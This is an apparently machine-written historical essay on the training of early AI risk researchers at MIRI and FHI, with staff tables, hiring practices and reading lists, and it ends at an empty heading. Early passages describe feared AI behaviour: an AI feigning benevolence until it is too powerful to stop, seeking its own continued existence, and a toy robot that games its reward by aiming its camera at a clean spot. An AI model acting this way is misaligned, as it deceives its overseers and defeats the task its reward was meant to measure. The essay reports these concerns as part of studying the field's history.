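# The disciplinary backgrounds of early AI risk researchers and their shortage of machine learning practitioners

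## The early AI risk community and the two questions about its skills

The early AI risk community consisted of a small number of people who worked full-time on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence between 2000 and 2016, and a wider circle who followed their work closely. Its researchers came mostly from mathematics, philosophy, software and physics. Few had trained or published in machine learning, the branch of computer science behind today's most capable AI systems. The community gathered mainly around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit now based in Berkeley, California; the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University; and the website LessWrong.

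### MIRI, FHI and LessWrong

MIRI is the oldest of them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist and writer, founded it in 2000 with the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The founders originally wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky later came to think this assumption was completely wrong. In a January 2024 strategy update, MIRI dates its turn to the safety problem to around 2003, but *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) had already described design features for a benevolent AI. From about 2006 to 2012, the institute put most of its effort into building a community of people who cared about AI risk. In 2013 it took its present name and made technical research its main work.

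Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, founded FHI in 2005 and brought in researchers from philosophy, computer science, mathematics and economics. AI was not the main subject at first. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, recalls that the early institute had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom and focused heavily on the ethics of human enhancement. That changed after 2009, when Bostrom began a book on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent loss). Its chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence*, a 2014 bestseller. FHI hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey as technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. The institute closed in 2024.

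LessWrong's origins go back to SL4, a mailing list about superintelligent AI and the far future that began in February 2000, according to Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community*. Yudkowsky found the standard of reasoning there poor, withdrew to work on AI safety alone, and made less progress than he had hoped. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, he then decided to teach the reasoning skills he thought such research needed, until a culture existed that could supply new researchers. He did this first on *Overcoming Bias*, a group blog he and the economist Robin Hanson wrote from November 2006, and from February 2009 on LessWrong itself. LessWrong was therefore partly a training ground for future AI safety researchers. The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) reports that the site had more than 100,000 unique visitors a month, and lists its subjects as rationality,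 probability theory, decision theory, cognitive science and catastrophic risks, but not machine learning.

### What the community feared

The central fear was an "intelligence explosion", a term the mathematician I. J. Good introduced in 1965. A machine able to do AI research could improve its own design. Each improvement would make it better at AI research and so able to improve itself further, and it would soon far surpass human intelligence. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) admitted that diminishing returns might slow this process, but thought it could well happen too fast for anyone to develop safety measures once it had begun.

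Early AI risk researchers worried that a machine far more capable than people would be indifferent to them rather than hostile, and might use the energy and materials humans need to survive for something else. They also warned that an unsafe AI might imitate benevolence until it was too powerful to stop, so good behaviour in early tests would be weak evidence of safety. Researchers at FHI turned similar discussions into two general claims. The orthogonality thesis holds that a highly intelligent agent can have almost any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals will tend to seek the same means, such as resources and their own continued existence.

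MIRI's proposed remedy was Friendly AI, meaning advanced AI designed from the start to have good goals and to keep them. Keeping them mattered because an AI that rewrites itself might make a million changes to its code, and a single bad change could be catastrophic. Yudkowsky and Salamon's group hoped for strong guarantees about such a system's goals, even where nobody could predict its exact actions.

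This framing is a view of what kind of problem AI risk is, and so of what work would count as progress. The 2010 paper assigns research on Friendly AI to theoretical computer scientists, who would study designs that modify themselves while keeping stable goals. It also proposes tasks for neuroscientists, social scientists and people with tools from economics or computer security. Machine learning comes up mainly as a source of risk, with better learning algorithms and enormous data sets among the reasons to take an early arrival of advanced AI seriously. The paper does suggest that an AI might learn human values by observing people and asking them questions, which sounds like a machine learning project, but none of its proposed research programmes involved training a model.

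### What a machine learning practitioner can do

Machine learning is a way of building programs that take their behaviour from data instead of from rules that a programmer writes by hand. A spam filter is the usual example. Someone collects, say, 50,000 emails with the label "spam" or "not spam" on each, and chooses a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. The formula turns an email into a guess. A second formula, the loss, measures how wrong the guess was. Training is a search for parameters that make the average loss small: for a model f with parameters θ, and n examples with inputs x and labels y, the computer tries to reduce

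(1/n) × Σ loss(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ).

It does this by adjusting the parameters slightly, many thousands of times, each time in the direction that lowers the total. The builder tests the finished model on emails left out of training, because a model can do well on its training examples just by memorising them.

Deep learning is machine learning with many-layered neural networks. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by parameters, adds up the results, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the output to the next layer. Large networks have millions of parameters or far more. People don't write these parameters and can't simply read off what they do, so researchers learn much of what they know about a network by running it. Deep learning was one approach among several until 2012, when a deep network won ImageNet, an image-recognition contest, by a wide margin. A competent machine learning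 researcher in 2005 might therefore never have trained a deep network.

A machine learning practitioner's advantage over a good logician or philosopher is mostly craft knowledge, which people pick up by training models that fail. The equations are a smaller part of it, since a mathematician can learn them quickly. Suppose a network that detects pneumonia in X-rays is right 95% of the time at the hospital that supplied the data, but 70% of the time at the hospital next door. The first hospital's scanner may leave a mark on images from the ward with the sickest patients, and the network may have learned to look for that mark. Scans of the same patient may have ended up in both the training set and the test set, or the two hospitals may label doubtful cases differently. A practitioner knows which of these to check first, how to build a better data set, and how to retrain the model without introducing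 a new fault.

### Three grades of background

A researcher may have no background in machine learning, some exposure to it, or experience as a practitioner. Exposure means a degree, job or coursework involving machine learning, without a record of published research in it. A practitioner has a record of training models or publishing machine learning research.

The share of the community that knew machine learning depends on what counts as knowing it. For example, if a group of 20 researchers has two practitioners, six people with only some exposure and 12 with none, the share is 10% counting only practitioners and 40% counting everybody with any exposure.

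The middle grade is the hardest to assign. A computer science degree listed in a short biography doesn't settle the matter, because a student could earn one in those years without training a model. An engineer who has trained models at a company for years without publishing is a practitioner under the definition above, but would look like a case of mere exposure in a search for papers. The count also depends on its date, since people learn on the job, and on whom it includes. Three of the people who wrote MIRI's 2010 paper were visiting fellows, and a count of permanent staff would leave them out.

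The community's skill mix is how training and experience were distributed across its researchers. It is more useful than a single percentage because one practitioner among 20 people may be enough to run an experiment, or may have nobody to run it with.

### A proof and an experiment

Research style means the usual form that the work takes. Two small examples show how far apart the styles can be.

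The first is a proof about an idealised agent. The agent has a utility function U, a rule that gives every outcome a score, and it always picks the action with the highest expected score. Someone offers to rewrite it so that it will choose by a different function, V. Let a be the action the agent would choose now and b the action it would choose after the rewrite. The agent has to judge the offer by U, because U is the function it has at the moment of choosing. But a is by definition the available action with the highest expected score under U, so

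E[U(b)] ≤ E[U(a)].

A change to its goals can never bring an agent of this kind a gain and will usually bring a loss, so the agent has no reason to accept one. Yudkowsky and colleagues made the same point with the example of Gandhi, who doesn't want to kill people and so would refuse a pill that would make him want to.

The argument assumes that the agent can correctly predict what the rewrite will do, and the mathematics of such predictions is hard. Suppose the agent acts only on what it can prove, and the rewrite would produce a successor that uses the same system of proof. To trust the successor in general, the agent would like to prove that whatever the system proves is true. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, implies that a consistent system strong enough for arithmetic can prove "if this system proves P, then P is true" only for statements P that it can already prove, so the agent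 cannot prove this in general. MIRI worked on problems of this kind for years as part of agent foundations, its mathematical research on idealised reasoners. In 2016 it sent five recent results to Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that was reviewing its work. One concerned systems that reason about computations like their own, and the other four concerned how to assign probabilities to logical statements that take too much computation to check.

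An experiment on a trained model is quite different. Suppose a researcher trains a small network to steer a simulated cleaning robot and rewards it whenever its camera shows a clean floor. The robot might learn to clean, or to point the camera at a spot that is already clean. The researcher trains the network 20 times from different random starting points and finds that in 13 of the runs the robot learns to point the camera at a clean spot instead of cleaning. She then changes the reward to depend on how much dirt the robot collects, trains the network 20 more times, and counts again.

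The proof covers every agent that meets its assumptions, including agents far beyond anything anyone can build. It gives no information about a system that breaks those assumptions, and a trained network may well not have a tidy function U. The experiment tests real systems, but only small, current ones, and a result about a toy robot may not carry over to a machine that can outwit its designers. Proofs can be worked out on a whiteboard, while experiments need computers, data and someone who can tell a discovery from a bug.

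Which of these weaknesses is worse depends partly on how and when transformative AI is developed. Open Philanthropy's technical advisers strongly agreed that the agent foundations work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. They were less sure about other cases, and some thought versions of MIRI's approach could have significant value. MIRI had announced in May 2016 that it would pursue a machine learning agenda alongside its agent foundations work.

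### The two questions

The first question is whether the researchers' skills shaped their research style more than their beliefs did. MIRI's researchers may have written proofs because they thought the problem required them, or because proofs were what they knew how to write. If half the researchers had been given five years of practice in training models, and everyone's beliefs about AI risk had stayed as they were in 2010, how much of the work would have changed?

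The second question is whether the community's mix of skills resulted from how it framed the problem. People who regard Friendly AI as a mathematical problem will look for mathematicians, and mathematicians will be the ones who find it attractive. On this account, the shortage of practitioners came from the community's beliefs rather than from chance.

These can sound like rival explanations. They aren't, as a simple causal diagram makes clear, where each arrow means "influences":

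- framing → skill mix
- recruitment channels → skill mix
- skill mix → research style
- framing → research style

The first question compares the last two arrows and asks whether style depended more on what people could do than directly on what they believed. The second is about the top arrow, so the answer to both can be yes. Suppose the founders of an institute hire logicians because they think the problem is one of logic. Ten years later, half the staff have come to expect advanced AI from deep learning, but they still prove theorems because learning a new trade would take them years. In this case, the founders' framing determined which skills the institute had, and those skills kept the style of work the same after the framing had changed.

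The diagram also shows why the fact that MIRI's mathematicians wrote mathematics is weak evidence that their training determined their research style. Framing has an arrow to skill mix and another to research style, so skills and style would go together even if skills had no influence on style. Recruitment channels also matter, because an organisation that finds its people through LessWrong and at mathematics contests, as the Singularity Institute planned to do in 2011, may end up with few practitioners even if it wanted to hire more.

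If the researchers mainly lacked skills, courses in machine learning would have changed their research. If the main constraint was how they framed the problem, the same courses would have taught logicians to train a network without giving them a reason to do it. The informative cases are people with an unusual combination of skills and beliefs, such as a practitioner who shared MIRI's fears or a logician who had come to expect advanced AI from deep learning.

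## How many researchers there were and what they had studied

In 2014, MIRI and FHI did almost all of the world's research on AI risk and together spent $1.75 million. Sebastian Farquhar gave these figures in AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), counting only organisations that explicitly aimed to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines. He estimated that spending reached about $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016, when more than 50 organisations had a programme of some kind.

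### The size of the field

The fifty organisations probably did not employ hundreds of researchers between them, because most had little money. MIRI alone had a budget of $1.75 million in 2016, which left an average of less than $100,000 for each of the others, and FHI and a few companies took a large part of that remainder. Much of the growth in small technical projects came from grants awarded in 2015 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks. A typical project probably funded a fraction of one person's time.

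Farquhar also estimated the size of the largest technical groups at the end of 2016. MIRI had seven research fellows. Google DeepMind, a London AI company that Google had bought in 2014, probably had 3 to 4 full-time equivalents (FTEs, where two half-time researchers count as one), most of whom had joined at the very end of the year. He gave 0.5 to 1.5 FTEs for OpenAI, then a year-old laboratory, and Google Brain, Google's deep learning group, but didn't make clear whether he meant each of them or both together. The total for all four groups is therefore 10.5 to 12.5 if he meant both together, and 11 to 14 if he meant each. The company figures are also uncertain because Farquhar relied on conversations and anecdotal information about hiring.

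Farquhar's spending figures are a worse guide to the number of people. He estimated that a researcher at a company cost roughly $300,000 a year, including overheads and computing. Several key researchers had moved from non-profits and universities to DeepMind and OpenAI, and he warned that someone who left a lightly funded post for OpenAI might cost about ten times as much afterwards. Each such move would sharply raise the field's spending without changing its headcount.

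Later reconstructions give higher numbers for these years. A 2025 dataset covers 70 technical AI safety organisations and includes their founding dates. Its compiler estimated each organisation's staff from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, and assumed it had been that size since its founding. This gave about 50 FTEs for 2015.

This assumption greatly overstates DeepMind's early numbers. The dataset lists DeepMind with 30 safety researchers and a founding date of 2010, so it adds 30 people to every year from 2010 onwards, including years when DeepMind had little or no safety team. The 2022 version of the dataset instead assumed that each organisation started with one person and grew linearly to its present size. With the 2025 figures, that method would give DeepMind about 13 safety researchers in 2016. Farquhar estimated that there were 3 to 4 at the end of that year, so the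 linear method is too high by a factor of three or four, and the constant one by a factor of seven to ten.

A reader who had been around in 2015 recalled at most 30 people doing what he would have called research on existential risk from AI, and the compiler agreed that 50 was too high. One person's memory is weak evidence, but 30 is compatible with Farquhar's figures, because his dozen or so people at four technical groups exclude FHI's researchers, MIRI's outside associates and the university grant-holders. A list drawn up in 2025 may also miss small groups that had closed by then, which would make its count too low, though probably not by much.

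There were therefore probably a few dozen AI risk researchers at most in 2015, and perhaps ten of them did full-time technical work. In a group that small, hiring one person could change the share with machine learning training by several percentage points.

### MIRI's research staff

MIRI's roster is the easiest to reconstruct, because the institute introduced new researchers to its donors by name. The table lists everyone it announced as a research fellow or assistant research fellow between March 2014 and April 2017 who had started by the end of that period. It also includes Yudkowsky, who was already there, and Mihály Bárász, who accepted a post but seems never to have taken it up. "None recorded" means only that MIRI's biographies of the person don't mention machine learning.

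| Researcher | Started | Degree | Earlier work | Machine learning before MIRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 2000 (founder) | Self-taught | – | None recorded |
| Benya Fallenstein | 2014 | Bachelor's, mathematics (Vienna) | – | None recorded |
| Nate Soares | 2014 | Not given | Software engineer, Google | None recorded |
| Patrick LaVictoire | March 2015 | PhD, mathematics (Berkeley) | Data science, Quixey | Job |
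| Jessica Taylor | August 2015 | Master's, computer science (Stanford) | – | Degree |
| Andrew Critch | September 2015 | PhD, mathematics (Berkeley) | Algorithmic trader, Jane Street | Doctoral research |
| Scott Garrabrant | December 2015 | PhD, mathematics (UCLA) | – | None recorded |
| Ryan Carey | September 2016 | Not given | Data scientist | Job, probably |
| Sam Eisenstat | April 2017 | Pure mathematics (Waterloo) | Deep learning work, Google | Job |
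| Marcello Herreshoff | April 2017 | Bachelor's, mathematics (Stanford) | Software engineer, Google | Job |
| Mihály Bárász | Apparently never | Master's, mathematics (Budapest) | Engineer, Google | None recorded |

Fallenstein and Soares were the first members of a full-time technical team at MIRI. MIRI (2014) mentioned no degrees when it announced their appointments. It said that Fallenstein had attended four of its workshops and contributed to several new results in Friendly AI theory, and that Soares had worked through much of MIRI's list of recommended courses in time for a workshop in December 2013. A later MIRI staff page, *Our Team*, lists Fallenstein's degree and Soares's job at Google. Robby Bensinger and Katja Grace joined part-time, Bensinger to write descriptions of open problems and Grace to work on forecasting.

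MIRI's research team grew from three to six in 2015, according to MIRI (2016). It hired four researchers, but Soares left research to become executive director. Three of the four new fellows had encountered machine learning before, in different ways. MIRI (2015) told its donors that LaVictoire had done applied machine learning and data science at Quixey, a technology company. Taylor had studied machine learning at Stanford, along with probabilistic programming, in which a researcher writes a statistical model as an ordinary computer program and general-purpose software works out which settings best explain the data. Critch's doctorate was on applying algebraic geometry, the study of shapes defined by equations, to machine learning models. A mathematician can do research like Critch's without ever fitting a model to data, but LaVictoire's job very likely required it.

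Garrabrant, the fourth, had used theoretical computer science to study enumerative combinatorics, the mathematics of counting arrangements. MIRI had noticed him as one of the most impressive participants in its summer fellows programme.

Bárász is the only person on the list whose status is hard to establish. He had a perfect score from the International Mathematical Olympiad, had attended MIRI's earliest workshops and was lead author of a paper on how programs that can read each other's source code could cooperate. In August 2015 MIRI announced that he would start that autumn, and in December it added a note that he had deferred until 2016. The following August, MIRI (2016) still expected him "at a future date". In October, in an online question session with readers, its chief operating officer named him as one of two new fellows who had signed on (MIRI, 2016). He is not among the four full-time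 researchers whose arrival MIRI reported in its *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017), or among the research hires it named in *2017 in review* (2018). The second omission is weak evidence, since that list also leaves out Herreshoff, who did start. Still, a count based on the 2015 announcement will include a researcher who probably never worked there full-time.

Abram Demski, the other fellow who had signed on by October 2016, was finishing a computer science PhD at the University of Southern California. He had researched cognitive architectures (designs for a complete artificial mind) and general AI. He and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who was on leave from a PhD programme in logic at Berkeley, both joined in 2017, after the period in the table.

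This explains Farquhar's figure of seven research fellows at the end of 2016. Six were the fellows from December 2015, and the seventh must have been Carey, who held a junior post as an assistant research fellow for a fixed term of one or two years. MIRI had wanted a core team of about ten. MIRI's *2016 in review* (2017) acknowledges that the research team had grown somewhat more slowly than expected, and still gives its size as seven in March 2017.

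Eisenstat and Herreshoff joined MIRI in the first half of April. Both came from Google, and MIRI described both as having backgrounds in mathematics and machine learning. Eisenstat had done research in mathematical logic as a student and had then worked on the automatic construction of deep learning models, or writing software that designs neural networks. Herreshoff had two honourable mentions in the Putnam, the leading mathematics contest for North American undergraduates, and had gained "a background in machine learning" in five years as a software engineer. By July, LaVictoire and Taylor had left.

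Staff lists omit some of the people who did MIRI's research. From 2015 the institute paid research associates at other institutions to spend a significant part of their time on its problems. These associates included Stuart Armstrong of FHI; Vanessa Kosoy, who had a mathematics degree from Tel Aviv and worked as an algorithm engineer; and Ramana Kumar, who worked on theorem-proving software at Cambridge. Garrabrant, Demski and Benson-Tilsen were associates before they became staff.

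The years before 2014 are much harder to reconstruct, and any percentage for the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) in 2005 or 2010 would be a guess. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists Michael Vassar as president from 2009 to 2012 and Luke Muehlhauser as executive director from 2011 to 2015. But the institute did little technical research before 2013, and much of the earlier writing came from visiting fellows and volunteers, whose degrees and past employers were not announced. Malo Bourgon and Alex Vermeer, who joined in 2012, had engineering degrees from the University of Guelph in Canada, but they came to help run the organisation rather than to do research.

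### FHI's research staff

Most researchers at FHI spent much of their time on other subjects, so they have to be counted differently. Farquhar describes FHI's AI work in 2014 as mainly macrostrategy (the study of which present actions matter most for humanity's long-term future), with only limited technical research.

LessWrong's *Future of Humanity Institute* lists Anders Sandberg, one of Bostrom's earliest colleagues there, as a computational neuroscientist, and Hanson as an outside associate. Toby Ord was a moral philosopher. Sandberg arrived in January 2006, after an interview with Oxford philosophy staff in which he explained some neuroscience and mentioned his web design skills, according to Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. His field borders on machine learning. Computational neuroscientists simulate networks of nerve cells and use some of the same mathematics,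 but they usually want to explain a brain, not make a program perform a task.

FHI's first two technical AI safety researchers were Armstrong, who had a PhD in mathematics from Oxford, and Dewey, who later moved to Open Philanthropy. Eric Drexler, who joined in 2011, was known as the father of nanotechnology and a pioneer of exploratory engineering, which uses established science to work out what unbuilt technologies could do. He also applied this approach to AI. None of the three was known for machine learning research when he joined FHI.

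Owain Evans was the first clear exception, though sorting FHI's staff by PhD subject would have missed him because his doctorate was in philosophy. The MIT Probabilistic Computing Project's *Former Members* lists him as moving to a postdoctoral post at Oxford in 2015. The group works on probabilistic programming, which Taylor had also studied. MIRI's *Grants and fundraisers* records that Evans won a grant of $227,212 the same year to develop algorithms that learn people's preferences from data even though people behave irrationally, and that Taylor was to collaborate on the project.

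FHI hired Jan Leike as a machine learning researcher in 2016. He had a PhD in reinforcement learning theory from the Australian National University, according to Foresight Institute's *Jan Leike*. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Leike's work was largely theoretical, and much of what he published consisted of proofs. One such paper, about a method for deciding when to explore and when to exploit what one already knows, won the best student paper award at the 2016 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence.

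Leike's fellowship at FHI lasted six months, according to MDWiki's *Jan Leike*, and he then went to DeepMind to do experimental safety research. He remained an FHI associate until at least March 2018, when Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*, introduced him as a DeepMind scientist. Annual lists of FHI's people would therefore include a machine learning specialist for several years, although the institute employed him for only about six months.

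The Future of Humanity Institute's *Annual Review 2016* reports that the institute had grown by a third to about 24 people by the end of that year, including associates and support staff. The three researchers it reported hiring for existing programmes that year were Leike; Piers Millett, a specialist in biological weapons policy; and Miles Brundage, who worked on AI policy. Counting all 24 people as AI researchers would make machine learning backgrounds look rarer among AI researchers than they were, because the total includes administrators, biosecurity experts and moral philosophers.

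### Two ways of counting

The two counts are easier to make at MIRI, where nearly all the researchers worked on AI. The first includes everyone who had any exposure to machine learning before arriving, and the second includes only practitioners.

| Date | Researchers | Any machine learning | Clear or probable practitioners |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2014 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| End of 2015 | 6 | 3 (50%) | 1 (17%) |
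| End of 2016 | 7 | 4 (57%) | 1 (14%) |
| Mid-April 2017 | 9 | 6 (67%) | 2 (22%) |

Some of MIRI's researchers therefore had a machine learning background from at least March 2015, and half did by the end of that year. The claim that they had none fits the 2014 team much better. That team was small but important, because people with no machine learning background on record had laid out the research programme that those with some exposure later joined. MIRI released its agent foundations research agenda in late 2014 and early 2015, and Soares was the main author of most of it.

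The practitioner column depends on several judgements. LaVictoire belongs there because of his job at Quixey, and Eisenstat probably does too, since working on building deep learning models automatically would almost certainly have required training many of them. Critch is arguable. His doctoral research was about machine learning models and could generously be counted as machine learning research, but it was mathematical and is little evidence of whether he could have made a model work. Carey and Herreshoff may have trained models in their earlier jobs or may only have worked near people who did. Taylor's training was at university. Counting Critch, Carey and Herreshoff as practitioners would raise the April 2017 total from two to five out of nine.

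The count of practitioners would be lower, and possibly zero, if they had to have published experiments on trained models before arriving. When MIRI announced these researchers, it mentioned doctorates, contest results and papers in logic, but no published machine learning experiments.

The rise in the first count could also partly reflect what MIRI chose to mention. In March 2014 it introduced Fallenstein and Soares by describing their contributions to Friendly AI theory, and had little reason to tell donors whether a software engineer from Google had taken a course in machine learning. By 2017 it had a research agenda about machine learning systems and good reason to mention such a course. Soares may have known more than his biography records, and Herreshoff's "background in machine learning" could mean five years of daily work or a few months on one project. This difference in reporting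 makes the zeros for 2014 less certain than they look, but it is unlikely to account for the whole change, because LaVictoire's job, Critch's doctorate and Eisenstat's work at Google are too specific to be only a new way of describing the same sort of person.

The share of FHI researchers with a background in machine learning depends mostly on whom one counts. Seven researchers had fields clear enough to classify: Bostrom, Sandberg, Ord, Armstrong, Drexler, Evans and Leike. Two of them, Evans and Leike, had a background in machine learning, or three if Sandberg's neuroscience counts. Only Armstrong, Drexler, Evans and Leike worked on technical AI safety in 2016, and among them the share was two out of four. Leike was already a machine learning practitioner when he arrived. By the strictest definition, Evans became one only after arriving, when he led the work on two reinforcement learning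 papers for workshops at NIPS, the main machine learning conference, in December 2016.

The ten researchers who started at MIRI and these seven at FHI make 17 people. Eight of them (47%) had some machine learning background, and four (24%) were clear or probable practitioners. The count of four overstates how many practitioners there were at any one time, because Leike had left FHI for DeepMind before Eisenstat came to MIRI. At the end of 2016, the two organisations that had done nearly all the work on AI risk two years earlier had two reasonably clear machine learning practitioners on their research staff, LaVictoire in Berkeley and Evans in Oxford. LaVictoire had left by July 2017.

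## What MIRI asked of the people it recruited

Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director, described the technical team he wanted in *Building toward a Friendly AI team* (2012), before MIRI had a full-time one. He asked for mathematical skill at about the level of an International Mathematical Olympiad medallist. Members should also be altruistic, trustworthy, hard-working, unusually rational, and so committed to reducing AI risk that Google or a hedge fund couldn't lure them away. He did not list machine learning experience, though he said there were other criteria. The omission is surprising because he expected most of the team's work to be on the architecture of AI systems, with only a minority on Friendliness theory.

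Muehlhauser thought that almost no one might meet all the criteria. He therefore planned to start with people who had the mathematical ability, which he considered the hardest quality to change, and train them in rationality and AI risk. The institute would then give those who became deeply committed a three-month trial.

Some readers doubted that contest medals were a good filter. One, who had won a medal at an international science olympiad, thought the questions had not required serious skill. He also estimated that mathematics medals would yield fewer than 500 candidates a year. Another medallist, who had used contest results to select students for a summer programme, replied that most people of that ability have no medal, but that contests give fewer false positives than almost any other sign available before a research career begins. That is a reasonable defence if the aim is to find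 talented people at 17, but few people that young have spent years training models, so an institute that looks for early promise will find few machine learning practitioners.

MIRI kept its emphasis on mathematics when it made technical research its main work. MIRI (2013) asked its supporters to put it in touch with any "smart, productive mathematicians" with the right background.

### Two reading lists

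MIRI's reading lists for aspiring researchers are the clearest record of the background it wanted. Louie Helm, a staff member, wrote the first, *Course recommendations for Friendliness researchers*, in January 2013. He and several interns picked courses from four leading universities. The list covers 22 subjects, from cognitive science to category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics that compares structures across fields.

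Machine learning is seventeenth on Helm's list. His examples were clustering and mixture models, statistical methods for sorting data into groups. Deep learning appears only in the last line, as one of four further subjects to look into, although a deep network had won the ImageNet contest a few months earlier. Helm also recommended a course in artificial intelligence, but warned that mainstream AI had no general algorithms and that researchers would have to go back to mathematics and build their own. One reader with a computer science degree had never taken a course in machine learning or AI, and thought a cursory understanding of most such topics was probably enough for now. In the same discussion, Muehlhauser said that MIRI was not yet looking for great programmers.

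Soares had worked through Helm's list before he joined MIRI. In November 2014 he replaced it with *A Guide to MIRI's Research*. The table compares the list with the first published version of the guide.

| Subject | Helm, January 2013 | Soares, November 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Set theory, logic, computability | Yes | Yes, as basics |
| Probability | Yes | Yes, as a basic |
| Model theory | Yes | Yes, for one research topic |
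| Discrete mathematics, linear algebra, category theory | Yes | Optional |
| Program verification | Yes | Optional |
| Type theory, topology | No | Optional |
| Decision theory, game theory | Last line only | Yes, for one research topic |
| Functional programming | Yes | No |
| Algorithms, numerical analysis | Yes | No |
| Quantum computing, parallel computing | Yes | No |
| Cognitive science, heuristics and biases | Yes | No |
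| Machine learning | Yes | No |
| Deep learning | Last line only | No |
| General AI textbook | Yes | No, but soon restored |

Soares attributed the differences mostly to the lists' purposes. Helm had included whatever seemed useful or somewhat relevant to Friendly AI, whereas Soares wanted only what a reader needed to understand MIRI's active research. He cut machine learning by the same rule as quantum computing and numerical analysis, so its omission is not evidence that he thought it worthless. But it does show that in late 2014 a person could understand all of MIRI's active research, and be ready to contribute to it, without knowing any machine learning. Soares wrote in the guide that the research was primarily mathematics and that many people wrongly expected it to be software engineering or machine learning.

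A reader who was trying to build a general AI in his spare time argued that the list should at least include *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. He thought theories of safe AI would be useless if they ignored the simplifications that every working program makes. Soares answered that knowledge of modern AI was an asset but not a prerequisite. He agreed that other approaches to Friendly AI would make more use of it, but said that MIRI had only three researchers and could not try everything at once. The textbook soon returned to the list, near the bottom.

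Soares brought machine learning back in a later version of the guide, listing it among the basics with statistics and artificial intelligence. He included statistics because it was useful for MIRI's machine learning agenda, so that entry can't be older than 2016. He recommended an introductory online course by Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist, for practical familiarity with machine learning. A reader who finished the course would have some exposure to machine learning but would be far from a practitioner.

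### Workshops as a hiring test

MIRI (2014) told would-be researchers who had done the reading to apply for a place at one of its research workshops instead of applying for a job. The institute had limited money for salaries, and in its 2013 strategy it said it could learn how to produce good research more quickly and cheaply by running small workshops, at about $5,000 each, than by hiring.

A workshop usually lasted a week and opened with a day or two of tutorials on a few unsolved problems, which the participants then tried to make progress on. A four-person workshop in November 2012 had set the pattern by producing a new probabilistic logic, which partly avoids a theorem of Alfred Tarski's about the limits on what a formal system can express about its own truths. MIRI's *2013 in Review* describes a larger, three-week workshop the following April with 12 participants, only five of whom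 stayed throughout. Three problems showed the most progress, and MIRI credited the approach to each one to a single participant: Paul Christiano for the probabilistic logic, Patrick LaVictoire for cooperation between programs, and Benya Fallenstein for how a self-modifying system could trust its successors. MIRI later hired LaVictoire and Fallenstein.

To be noticed, then, a candidate had to come up with a useful formal idea within days about a problem somebody else had posed. In June 2014 the institute considered offering cash prizes for similar achievements, such as solving the difficulty that Löb's theorem creates for self-modifying agents, or writing the winning program in a tournament of decision algorithms.

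Competition for workshop places was fairly stiff. Between June and December 2013, 227 people sent serious applications. MIRI judged 60 of them promising and had 47 applications still to process. Of the 60, 23 attended a workshop that year, about half of whom had previously had little or no contact with MIRI.

Across the five workshops of 2013 there were 35 different researchers, of whom MIRI expected to hire two. Fifteen had doctorates:

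- nine in mathematics
- four in computer science
- one in cognitive science
- one in philosophy and computer science jointly

The review does not record how many participants had worked in machine learning. Some of the computer scientists and some of the 20 participants without a doctorate may have. Muehlhauser's main complaint was that the group was inexperienced. Almost all were under 30 and had few publications, and he thought older researchers would know more of the related results and be better at writing papers for peer review. He also reported that the top researchers MIRI hoped to work with often found its problems too informal, or so unclear that understanding them would take more effort than they were willing to make.

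The workshops were also a poor test of newcomers' ability. MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) says that people who had not been following the research for long found it hard to contribute. MIRI responded by planning tutorials in several cities, paying for independent local workshops called MIRIx, and reserving most of its own research workshops for "veterans". It had also noticed that the people who contributed most had read and been influenced by Yudkowsky's blog posts on rationality. Doing well at a workshop therefore partly reflected how long someone had been part of the community. Even an accomplished machine learning researcher with only a week to spare would probably have done badly.

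Muehlhauser told a questioner online that most of MIRI's agenda required training in computer science with an unusually strong focus on logic. He described the work as closer to the more theoretical parts of computer science, such as program analysis, which works out what a program will do by studying its code, than to what mathematicians mean by mathematical research. He expected the scope to widen. For example, LaVictoire had proposed studying the stability of goals in a machine learning system, which would need more ordinary AI knowledge than MIRI's work usually did. "Mathematician" is thus a loose description of the person MIRI wanted, since a logician from a computer science department would have suited it better than most people with a doctorate in geometry.

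After MIRI's research team doubled in 2015, Malo Bourgon, then a program manager there, described how people joined. A candidate usually began by working on MIRI's problems at a MIRIx group or on its online research forum, then attended a workshop in the San Francisco Bay Area, and MIRI paid for the flights. If that went well, the candidate might do part-time research under contract before taking a full-time post. Bourgon looked for interest in the problems and strong talent in mathematics or another quantitative subject. An academic career would help because it taught more mathematics, but it was not necessary. Soares described a second route, in which people chose an open problem from the forum, solved it and posted the solution. A third route was the summer fellows programme, through which MIRI had found Garrabrant.

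Under this procedure, someone with no doctorate or publications could get a job by proving a theorem, and Soares went from reading textbooks to a research post in about a year. People who knew machine learning could also be hired, as some were in 2015, but they had to show that they could work on agent foundations. A practitioner whose main talent was making models work, or finding out why they failed, had no comparable way to show it.

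### From type theory to machine learning

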